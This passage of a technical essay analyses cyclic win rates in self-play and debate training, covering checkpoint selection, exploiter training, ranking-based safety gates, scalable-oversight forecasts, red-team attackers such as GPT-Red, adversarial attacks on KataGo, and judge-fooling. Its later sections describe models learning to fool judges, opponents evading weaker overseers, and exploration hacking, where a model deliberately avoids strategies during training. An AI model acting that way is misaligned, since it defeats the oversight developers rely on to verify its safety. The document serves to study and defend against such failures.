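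This is enough to find a fast cycle but not a slower one. Two generators and two critics saved 5% apart have four pairings, all inside the band, so the results would show a reversal like the one in the first table. But the generator from 40% of the way through training was never paired with the critic from 80%, for example, just as B never plays D when only neighbouring checkpoints are paired.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the generator's accuracy and its progress in cross-play levelled off at about the same time, roughly 40% of the way through training. This supports their view that the generator had stopped improving, but it doesn't rule out a slow cycle. The generator could keep changing how it presents its solutions, and the critic how it attacks them, while the share of correct answers stays the same.

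Checking for a slow cycle would not take many debates. Suppose one of two distant generators did 20 points better than the other against one critic and 20 points worse against another, as in the third run of the first table. About 100 debates in each of the four pairings would confirm both leads 80% of the time. A full grid of five widely spaced checkpoints in each role would have 25 pairings and need about 2,500 debates. The developer would then have to confirm any reversal with new debates, as with any cycle found by searching.

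## Which checkpoint should be kept when none beats all the others?

The choice depends on what the checkpoint will be used for after training. A developer could keep the checkpoint with the best average result, the one with the best worst result, or the one that scores best on some measure outside the contest. The developer could also keep several and use the equilibrium mixture, which for the four checkpoints is 25% B, 50% C and 25% D.

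| Kept | against A | against B | against C | against D | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 70% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| D | 95% | 30% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Mixture | 81% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

(A checkpoint wins half its matches against a copy of itself.)

### The best average

D has the best average, 61.7% compared with 60% for B and C, but only because A is in the pool.

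The average is still the right criterion if the pool resembles the opponents the checkpoint will meet, because it is then the expected win rate. But it is hard to know who those opponents will be. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, trained a small language model to play repeated hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point from the hider if the actions match, and loses one to the hider if they differ. The table shows how many points three checkpoints from one training run gained or lost as the hider in a 50-round match.

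| Checkpoint | against a simple rule | against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 updates | +25.1 | −7.3 |
| After 300 updates | +30.0 | −10.1 |
| After 600 updates | +33.4 | −17.5 |

The simple rule repeats or switches its action depending on whether it won the last round. The training opponents included this rule but not GPT-5.4. If less than about 31% of future matches were against GPT-5.4, the last checkpoint would have the best average. Between 31% and 64%, the middle checkpoint would, and above 64%, the first would. These thresholds are rough because each number comes from only 20 matches.

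### The least bad worst result

Ranked by worst result, B and C tie at 40% and D falls to last. This rule has two advantages over the average. Extra copies of a checkpoint don't affect it, and a Condorcet winner, if there is one, always ranks first, because every other checkpoint loses to it and so has a worst result below 50%.

It gives no way to break the tie between B and C. C beats B head to head, but B has the better second-worst result, 70% to C's 60%. Adding a single opponent could also break the tie in either direction. For example, one that beats C 70% of the time and loses to B would favor B.

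A checkpoint's lowest measured win rate is usually lower than its true lowest win rate. If a checkpoint has a true win rate of 50% against each of 19 others and plays 150 games against each, its lowest measured win rate will average about 42%. Checkpoints that have played more opponents, or fewer games against each, will therefore look more vulnerable than they are.

### A measure outside the contest

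If a developer wants correct answers and has even a few hundred questions with known answers, accuracy on those questions is a better guide than the win-rate matrix. A cycle among B, C and D doesn't matter if D is clearly the most accurate.

However, a few hundred questions may not be enough to show that. Telling a checkpoint that answers 75% correctly from one that answers 70% correctly takes about 980 questions per checkpoint, at the error rates used earlier. Fewer are needed if both checkpoints answer the same questions, because some of the random variation cancels out. The questions also have to resemble the real task, and in debate the tasks that matter most may have no answer key.

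### Using the mixture

The mixture wins at least half its matches, on average, against every saved checkpoint, which no single checkpoint does. The simplest way to use the mixture is to keep all three checkpoints and draw one at random for each task.

The guarantee holds only if opponents can't tell which checkpoint they are facing. An opponent who could tell would play C against B, D against C and B against D. The mixture would then win 37.5% of matches, less than the 40% that B or C alone is guaranteed to win against the same pool. A developer who draws one checkpoint at random and uses it for a month gives opponents plenty of time to work out which it is.

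A more basic objection is that a guarantee about the mixture's average doesn't apply to each model in it. D handles a quarter of tasks, and on those it loses to B 70% of the time, regardless of how C would have done. Suppose D gave dangerous advice in 4% of conversations and B and C never did. The mixture would give dangerous advice in only 1%, but that wouldn't justify approving D, because each model in a mixture has to be acceptable by itself.

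Mixing also helps only against an opponent who can exploit a predictable choice. When the task is answering questions, the mixture's accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it can't be higher than the best member's. If B, C and D answered 74%, 70% and 72% of questions correctly, the mixture would answer 71.5% correctly, and the developer would do better to keep B. For a debate trained to produce good answers, the mixture is therefore a poor choice for deployment, although it may still be useful as a set of training opponents.

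A developer might prefer to train one model to behave like the mixture. A single model can learn to mix its answers. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to name a favourite colour, using invented preferences that formed a cycle among red, green and blue. Standard training from human feedback, which fits one score to each answer, produced a model that always output green, while a method designed to find the equilibrium produced one that output each colour about a third of the time.

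That experiment trained the mixture directly, and each choice was a single word. Copying a mixture of checkpoints into one new model (*distilling* it) is harder because each checkpoint has its own way of playing a whole game. If the new model opens as B would, it has to continue as B would and not switch to C's strategy halfway through.

Small copying errors can also make a model much easier to exploit. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes that in games with several players, a small imitation error limits how much the copy's ordinary score can drop, though the limit loosens with the square of the game's length. But the same error gives no usable limit, in general, on how exploitable the copy is. One reason is that an opponent can steer the game into positions that the original rarely reached, where the copy had little to learn from. The developer should therefore treat a distilled model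 as a new checkpoint and test it from the beginning.

### Opponents nobody has saved

Every choice so far, apart from the outside measure, relies on the saved checkpoints as opponents. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) splits exploitability into two parts to show what this leaves out:

exploitability = what the best saved opponent can win + what the best possible opponent can win beyond that.

For the mixture of B, C and D, the first part is zero. But a newly trained opponent that won 60% against B, 65% against C and 55% against D would win about 61% against the mixture, and the developer could not have predicted this from the matrix. The second part can be large even when the pool contains everything needed for a perfect mixture, because the developer may have computed a different mixture.

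In a small game, a computer can find the best possible opponent exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* does by linear programming. In a large game, the developer has to train an opponent and see how well it does.

### Training an opponent against a frozen checkpoint

The developer freezes the checkpoint, then trains a new model, the *exploiter*, which is rewarded only for beating it. Since the checkpoint never changes, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. After training, the exploiter plays new games with its random exploration turned off, and its win rate is the estimate.

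*Beyond Reasoning* applied this to checkpoints of Solly, the liar's poker program. In the three-player game, exploiters won about 1.0 units per round against a checkpoint from very early in training but only about 0.25 against later ones. (A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.) The final Solly was still exploitable in the two-player game, where it won 60% of hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against OpenAI's o3, but only 44% against an exploiter.

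Apart from luck in the test games, the estimate is a lower bound, because a better exploiter might win more. Timbers and colleagues measured how far short their method fell by testing it on very simple Texas hold'em players whose exploitability they could calculate. It found 99% of the possible winnings against a player that chose moves at random, but only 69% against one that always called. A poker-specific method found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one that always called, so either method alone would have underestimated how exploitable one of the players was.

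If an exploiter fails to beat a checkpoint, that is weak evidence that the checkpoint is safe. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against checkpoints of their own version of AlphaZero. The exploiter learned to beat the checkpoint saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect it had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against the later checkpoints. They suggest starting the exploiter from a network that has already learned from the target's games, instead of from random weights. A developer with a pool of saved opponents could start from the one that does best against the target. For example, C already wins 60% of its games against B, so an exploiter trained against B should do at least as well. If it can't, the training has failed.

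Training several exploiters reduces the problem. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trained three by different methods and reported the highest result, and the other two came within 3% to 6% of it on the paper's test problems. This agreement is reassuring, though similar methods could all miss the same weakness. *Beyond Reasoning* tried a network with layers four times as large, and it did no better.

How an exploiter wins matters as well as how often. In Go, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter beat a strong program by taking advantage of how computers score unfinished positions. Human players would have scored those positions as wins for the program. In a debate, an exploiter may learn to fool the judge instead of exposing the checkpoint's errors. Before blaming the checkpoint, the developer should read some of the exploiter's debates and have a different judge evaluate them.

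The main reason not to train exploiters against every checkpoint is the compute required. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. At that rate, testing 20 checkpoints once each would take 1,360 chip-days, while testing three finalists would take 204. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the compute by picking the model with the highest Elo rating from each training method and training exploiters against only those. When checkpoints beat each other in a cycle, a shortlist based on Elo alone could leave out the one that is hardest to exploit.

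Suppose exploiters trained with equal effort won 72% against B, 66% against C and 75% against D. C's worst win rate would now be 34%, B's 28% and D's 25%, which breaks the tie in favour of C. This conclusion is tentative, because another training run might find a better way to beat C.

### The best of many looks better than it is

Suppose 20 equally strong checkpoints each play 150 games against the same opponent, and each would win half its games in the long run. The luckiest of them will win about 58% on average. It would pass a 55% promotion gate by chance, and a developer who reported its 58% would overstate its strength.

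Some of the top checkpoint's lead over the average is usually real. If the checkpoints' true win rates varied about as much as chance makes the measured ones vary, roughly half of that lead would disappear in new games. More games reduce the overestimate of the top checkpoint's win rate, and more checkpoints increase it.

A confidence interval doesn't correct for selecting the best of several checkpoints if it is calculated as if the winner were the only one examined. In another run by Xie and colleagues, the last checkpoint gained 0.75 points per match against one of their harder opponents, averaged over both roles, which is equivalent to winning 50.75% of rounds. They call it the best checkpoint they inspected, "not an independently confirmed selection", because they had looked at checkpoints repeatedly without setting any matches aside. They also say that their intervals leave out the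 uncertainty from selection. Even without that uncertainty, the intervals for both roles included zero.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of games and report its result from another. The second set has to be new in every respect that could have helped the winner, so for debate it needs new questions as well as new debates. If the chosen checkpoint does badly, the developer can't try the runner-up on the same reserved games, then the next, until one passes, because that would be using the reserved games for selection.

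The same applies to exploiters. If a developer trains three and keeps the one with the highest win rate, they should measure its win rate again on new games before reporting it.

### A budget for 20 checkpoints

A full round robin of 20 checkpoints has 190 pairs. At 150 games per pair, enough to detect most 60% win rates, that takes 28,500 games. Some questions can be answered with far fewer.

| Purpose | Pairs | Games per pair | Total |
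|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 190 | 150 | 28,500 |
| Test one leader against all the others | 19 | 150 | 2,850 |
| Test a mixture of three against the whole pool | 54 | 150 | 8,100 |
| Rough round robin, then a final among five | 190, then 10 | 40, then 240 | 10,000 |

Checking whether a leader beats the other 19 checkpoints takes fewer games than a full round-robin, because the others don't have to play each other. But all 19 wins have to be established. If the leader's true win rate were 60% against each of them, 150 games per opponent would establish all 19 wins only about 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 370 games per opponent, or about 7,000 in total. The number needed is often lower, since a late checkpoint usually beats early ones easily.

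The two-stage plan in the last row takes about a third as many games as the full round robin. The first stage measures each checkpoint's average win rate to within about two percentage points, which is enough to discard the weak ones. The second stage plays 240 new games per pair, the number needed to establish a cycle in which each of three checkpoints beats the next in 60% of games.

A developer can also compute a mixture without playing every pair. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) tests this by simulating between 5% and 70% of a matrix and measuring how exploitable the resulting mixture is in the full matrix. It reports that such budgets can't guarantee accurate estimates across the whole matrix. The mixture may still be good, but the developer has to check it against the opponents left out of the calculation.

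### Choosing comparisons as results come in

A developer could also let earlier results decide which matches to play next. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 step-by-step evaluation methods. At each step, a method chooses two agents and a task, receives both scores and updates its ranking. The paper measures how far each method's ranking is from the true one, averaged over 10,000 steps.

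One experiment used synthetic data for eight agents on 50 tasks, where each task's ranking was a distorted copy of one true ranking. The other used simulated scores for eight agents on 57 Atari games, based on published results. The table shows the error in identifying and ordering the top three agents, where zero is perfect.

| Method | Invented data, similar tasks | Invented data, varied tasks | Atari |
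|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Test strong-looking agents more often | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Elo, refitted to all results so far | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Choose a representative set of tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

(The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every result.)

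Elo was never the best method but was reliable everywhere, so Lanctot and colleagues recommend it. Averaging scores was excellent on the invented data but among the worst methods on Atari. Nash averaging again put its weight on the hardest tasks, where the rankings could be far from the true ranking.

The results give only weak support for adaptive choice. Eleven of the 17 methods picked both agents and tasks at random, and only three adapted the choice of task. The one that did best on varied tasks kept all 50 tasks in its best setting, so its advantage probably came from how it combined the scores, not from adapting the choice of task. On Atari, settings that dropped more than half of the games nearly tripled its error.

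The researchers also added eight near-copies of randomly chosen agents. Elo's error on the original eight rose from 0.009 to 0.017. Ranked pairs is clone invariant in theory, but its error rose from 0.020 to 0.039. Clone invariance means that copies don't change how the original agents are ranked when the data are complete, but here the copies used up comparisons that would otherwise have gone to the originals.

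The study assumes one true ranking, so it doesn't test what happens with B, C and D. When checkpoints form a cycle, their Elo ratings depend on the match schedule. A developer who chooses matches adaptively should therefore use the results to decide what to test next, and base the final choice on a balanced set of games.

### A selection procedure

1. Before playing any matches, decide what the checkpoint is for and which criterion follows from that, including how to break a tie. Set aside questions or starting positions for the final test.
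2. Play every pair about 40 times, including checkpoints far apart in training. Give each side every role or speaking order equally often.
3. Shortlist about five checkpoints. Include the leaders by average and by worst result, every checkpoint with a large share of the equilibrium mixture, and the leaders on any outside measure.
4. Have the finalists play each other in new games, about 240 per pair. If one beats the rest, test it against the remaining checkpoints too. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner, and it is the natural choice unless the outside measure disagrees.
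5. If no finalist beats all the others, train at least three exploiters against each one, with equal effort, and replay the strongest in new games.
6. Apply the criterion from step 1.
7. Test the chosen checkpoint on the reserved material and report that result, even if it is disappointing.

If the finalists form a cycle, no single one is best, so the developer should report the whole set even when deploying only one member. The report should include the win rates between members, the number of games used to estimate them, each member's weight in the mixture, the strongest exploiter's result against each member, the number of checkpoints initially considered, and the rule used to choose the deployed checkpoint.

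A report on the four checkpoints might read: "B, C and D each beat A, but C beats B (60%), D beats C (60%) and B beats D (70%), with 240 games per pair. The equilibrium mixture is 25% B, 50% C and 25% D. The strongest exploiters won 72% of games against B, 66% against C and 75% against D. We chose C because we had decided in advance to keep the checkpoint with the highest worst-case win rate."

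## Do safety checks based on rankings survive non-transitivity?

Developers compare models to choose a checkpoint and to decide whether a model is safe to release. For example, they may require only that a new version look at least as safe as the last one, or they may treat a high rank as evidence that a model will withstand attack. This reasoning assumes that a result against one opponent carries over to others, which is false when the results form a cycle.

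### Comparing each version with the last one

Suppose a developer releases models B, C and D in that order, and compares their safety by having a judge pick the safer of two models' responses to the same risky request. C beats B and D beats C, so the developer approves each new model. But the judge prefers B's response to D's 70% of the time, so the two approvals don't show that D is at least as safe as B.

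A chain of approvals can even lead to a model that is worse than the first one in every respect. In the invented example below, each cell gives the share of dangerous requests that a version wrongly answers. The developer approves a version if it does better than the previous one in at least two of the three areas.

| Version | Weapons | Hacking | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 1% | 2% |
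| 3 | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 7% | 9% |

Every version passes, even though version 4 is worse than version 1 in all three areas. Few developers would openly adopt this rule, but a judge who prefers the response that is better on most criteria applies a similar one.

If the developer compared versions by a single number, such as the average of the three failure rates, the rankings could not form a cycle. The averages are 2%, 3%, 4.7% and 6.7%, so the developer would have rejected version 2. But safety could still decline slowly if the developer allowed some tolerance for noise. If each version may be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten approvals can add five percentage points to the failure rate.

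The remedy in both cases is to compare each new version directly with the first approved one as well as the latest, which adds only one comparison per release. A developer could also require a new version to do at least as well as every earlier one. As with a strict promotion gate, which versions pass would depend on the order in which they arrive, but that matters less for safety because the developer can keep using an approved version while finding out why the new one does worse.

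Similar concerns apply to *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers mostly use them after development to justify a deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life. If developers updated the same safety case for each new version, they could keep a record of every known hazard in it, and the argument for version 4 would then have to address the areas where version 1 did better.

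### Forecasting oversight from ratings

Developers can also use ratings to predict contests that nobody has run. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how often a weaker model could successfully supervise a stronger one. They had language models play games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. In their three-round debate game, the judge is the overseer. In Mafia, which is much like Werewolf, five villagers are the overseers and one secret Mafia member is their opponent.

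Each model has two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, which predict results in the usual way. Fitted lines relate these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by their Chatbot Arena ratings, and could be flat where models were too weak to play the game or too strong to improve at it. In debate, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. In Mafia, they were better in both roles, with the larger improvement as villagers.

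The lines predict the result for an overseer and an opponent of any ability. When the gap between them is large, a developer can divide it into steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probability of overall success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The target is 400 points more capable than the trusted model. In a single step, the advantage and the gap cancel, so oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the chance of success is 76% at each step and 58% overall. Three steps give 56% overall, so two steps work best.

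Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the number of steps chosen this way, oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 13.5% in Mafia. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Both figures are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models they tested ran from 1103 to 1377, a spread of only 274 points.

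The forecasts also assume that ratings capture everything about a matchup. Suppose two ratings predict an even contest, but the opponent has learned arguments that work unusually well on this particular judge, worth 100 points. The judge's real chance is then

1/(1 + 10^(100/400)) = 0.36.

So the forecast is 50% and the true figure is 36%. Over two such steps, the forecast is 25% and the true figure is 13%. An error of the same size in the overseer's favour would raise a 50% chance to 64%. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many chains, but if training rewards a model for satisfying one particular overseer, the errors will probably favour the model.

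Engels and colleagues don't test for this kind of error. They choose the ratings that best fit the observed win rates and compute confidence intervals by refitting the same formula to resampled data, so the intervals account for chance variation in the sample but not for the formula being wrong. They use a formal criterion to choose the shape of each line, but it only compares the shapes with each other. They plot the win rate for every pairing but don't check whether one judge does better than another against some debaters and worse against others.

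An error of 100 points would be hard to see in any one debate pairing. The researchers used 20 questions from each of four datasets. If a judge saw 20 debates between copies of a model, the standard error of an even win rate would be about 11 percentage points, and a 100-point error would change the win rate by only 14. A test of the whole grid, like Singh and Davidov's lack-of-fit test, would be more likely to detect such errors.

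The researchers also acknowledge that they ran only single steps of oversight. In a real chain, the steps may depend on one another, which would make simple multiplication wrong.

### Attackers against earlier and later defenders

When an attacker and a defender train against each other, a developer needs to know whether either is making lasting progress. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) faced this question in *GPT-Red*, which describes a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models. This attacker earned reward for making a defender fail. The defenders trained at the same time and earned reward for resisting the attacks and completing their original task.

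In a smaller preliminary experiment, the attacker's success rate rose and fell as the defender learned to resist one approach and the attacker found another. The researchers consider this healthy. But the same pattern could appear if the attacker were returning to old approaches that the defender could no longer resist.

To check, they matched saved attackers with defenders from both earlier and later in training. Later attackers were "nearly monotonically better" at breaking all the defenders, so the attackers ranked in almost the same order against every defender. If the attackers had been cycling, some later attacker should have done clearly worse than an earlier one against an old defender. DeepMind's debate study couldn't rule out a slow cycle because it matched only checkpoints close together in training.

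This is good evidence that the attacker improved, though only on one type of task. Self-play with changing defenders also seems to have mattered. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it trained on and did worse against others, although they give no figures for this.

In another experiment, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the defenders had different weaknesses. The developer's choice of attacks can therefore change which defender looks most robust.

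OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios that neither model had trained on, GPT-Red succeeded less often against each newer model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. Part of this improvement may come from the order of training, because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, but GPT-Red had only trained against models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. The researchers say that robustness is far from solved.

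### A superhuman Go program with a weak nemesis

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and with 4,096 search steps per move it is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

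The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, yet the amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. (The researchers call the strategy "cyclic" because of the ring, not because of the cycle in the results.)

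A rating based on games against ordinary players would put KataGo far above every human and the adversary below amateurs, so it would predict an easy win for KataGo. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top theory suggests that cycles should be rare among very strong players, but that offers little protection against a weak player that is good at beating one particular opponent.

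People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

The adversary's strategy that beat the newest KataGo network also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but poorly against a still earlier one. After a long series of improvements, the latest release can therefore be vulnerable to an opponent that a much weaker early release resists.

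Defending against the known adversary was easier than making KataGo robust. KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the ring strategy, and the original adversary then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with a larger search.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others, repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three. The table includes the earlier result from May 2023.

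| Defended program | Attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |

These figures don't show a trend, because the amount of search differs and more search generally helps the defender.

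In each of the nine rounds, the defender trained against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. In matches across rounds, both sides generally did well against opponents from earlier rounds, and the final defender beat all eight earlier attackers. As in OpenAI's checkpoint comparison, the results suggested steady progress, with no sign of a cycle.

But the separately trained attacker, which started from an early version of the original adversary, won 81% of its games after using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. An orderly grid of results shows progress against the opponents in the grid, but a defender can make strong progress against them and still be easy for a new opponent to beat.

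Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play partly causes the weakness, because a program may rarely explore unusual positions when its opponent has the same strengths and habits. They haven't shown this directly, but changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness.

### Checks that don't need a ranking

*Fixed tests with ground truth* score every version on the same questions, and these scores can't form a cycle. But the tests can become outdated when developers train on similar material. By May 2023, the original Go adversary had in effect become a fixed test that KataGo could pass without being robust.

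*Thresholds on worst-case results* let a developer judge each version on its own. In the table of four versions, a limit of 5% in every area would have stopped version 2 because it answered 6% of requests about weapons. A threshold also lets a developer reject every version. In the selection example, C had the best worst-case result of the three finalists, but exploiters still won 66% of games against it, so all three would fail a limit of 60%.

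Verifying that a model's failure rate is below a low limit takes many tests. If a model has no failures in n independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The result applies only to the kinds of request or attack tested, and the Go defenders failed against a new kind of attack.

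A developer can also set a minimum for the computing power needed to train a successful attacker, which is one of Tseng and colleagues' measures of robustness. This gives each version a single number, but there may be successful attackers that take less computing power to train than any found so far.

*Hidden-answer audits* test whether a judge's approval still reflects correctness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou kept a set of correct answers hidden from both the model and the judge, and used them only to measure accuracy.

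Over two rounds of training, the judge's approval rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. Ranking the models by approval would have put the trained one clearly ahead of the original, with no cycle to suggest a problem. An audit of just 20 hidden questions would have been enough to reveal the problem, since the judge would have accepted about 19 answers and only about four would have been correct.

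In a comparison run, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the correct answer instead. Approval no longer outpaced accuracy, and accuracy rose slightly, which suggests that rewarding the judge's approval caused the problem.

The gap was so large partly because Zhou had told the model to answer without reasoning step by step, which kept accuracy low. In the notation used for debate, where q is the share of correct answers and a and b are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, the gap between approval and accuracy is

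(1 − q)b − q(1 − a).

This gap can't be larger than 1 − q, the share of wrong answers. The original model got 21% of answers right, so the ceiling was 79 percentage points, and the measured gap was 74. When the model could reason and was usually right, the gap was only about 9 to 12 points. The effect also varied between runs. With a different model, Gemma, approval rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs.

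Even when judges from three model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. Making the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate's worked much better. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit to one first. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem. The judge in this experiment could solve 93% of the problems by itself, while developers want debate for tasks where the judge often can't.

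Zhou notes that debate works differently, because an opponent can point out errors. In DeepMind's study, adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer, but the researchers needed an answer key to confirm this.

### What a debate safety case requires

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to argue that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe. The agent would work inside an AI company, in an offline data centre, and the main danger they consider is that it might deliberately produce false research. Their argument has four main claims:

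1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the share of mistakes small.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

The first claim requires the policy to be close to equilibrium, which a high rank can't establish. At a global equilibrium, neither debater could improve its average result by switching to any other policy, including one that nobody has trained. Elo ranks D first among the four checkpoints, but B beats D 70% of the time, so D is far from equilibrium even within this pool.

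Buhl and colleagues suggest checking for two signs that training has settled: further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable. But debaters that are cycling can look settled too, so a developer should also have checkpoints from distant parts of training debate each other. If the debaters are cycling, the safety argument might apply to the average policy but not to the deployed checkpoint. Further training during deployment might not help, because the agent could keep cycling.

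Even if training has settled, there may be a better policy that training never tried. The researchers worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. One test they propose is to freeze one debater and train the other further against it. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't avoiding successful strategies.

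This is the same method as training an exploiter, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence. The Go results suggest repeating it with several new opponents that start from different places.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and they don't think current techniques can make their argument strong. They suggest combining the argument with independent evidence from tests of the agent's behaviour and studies of its internal workings.
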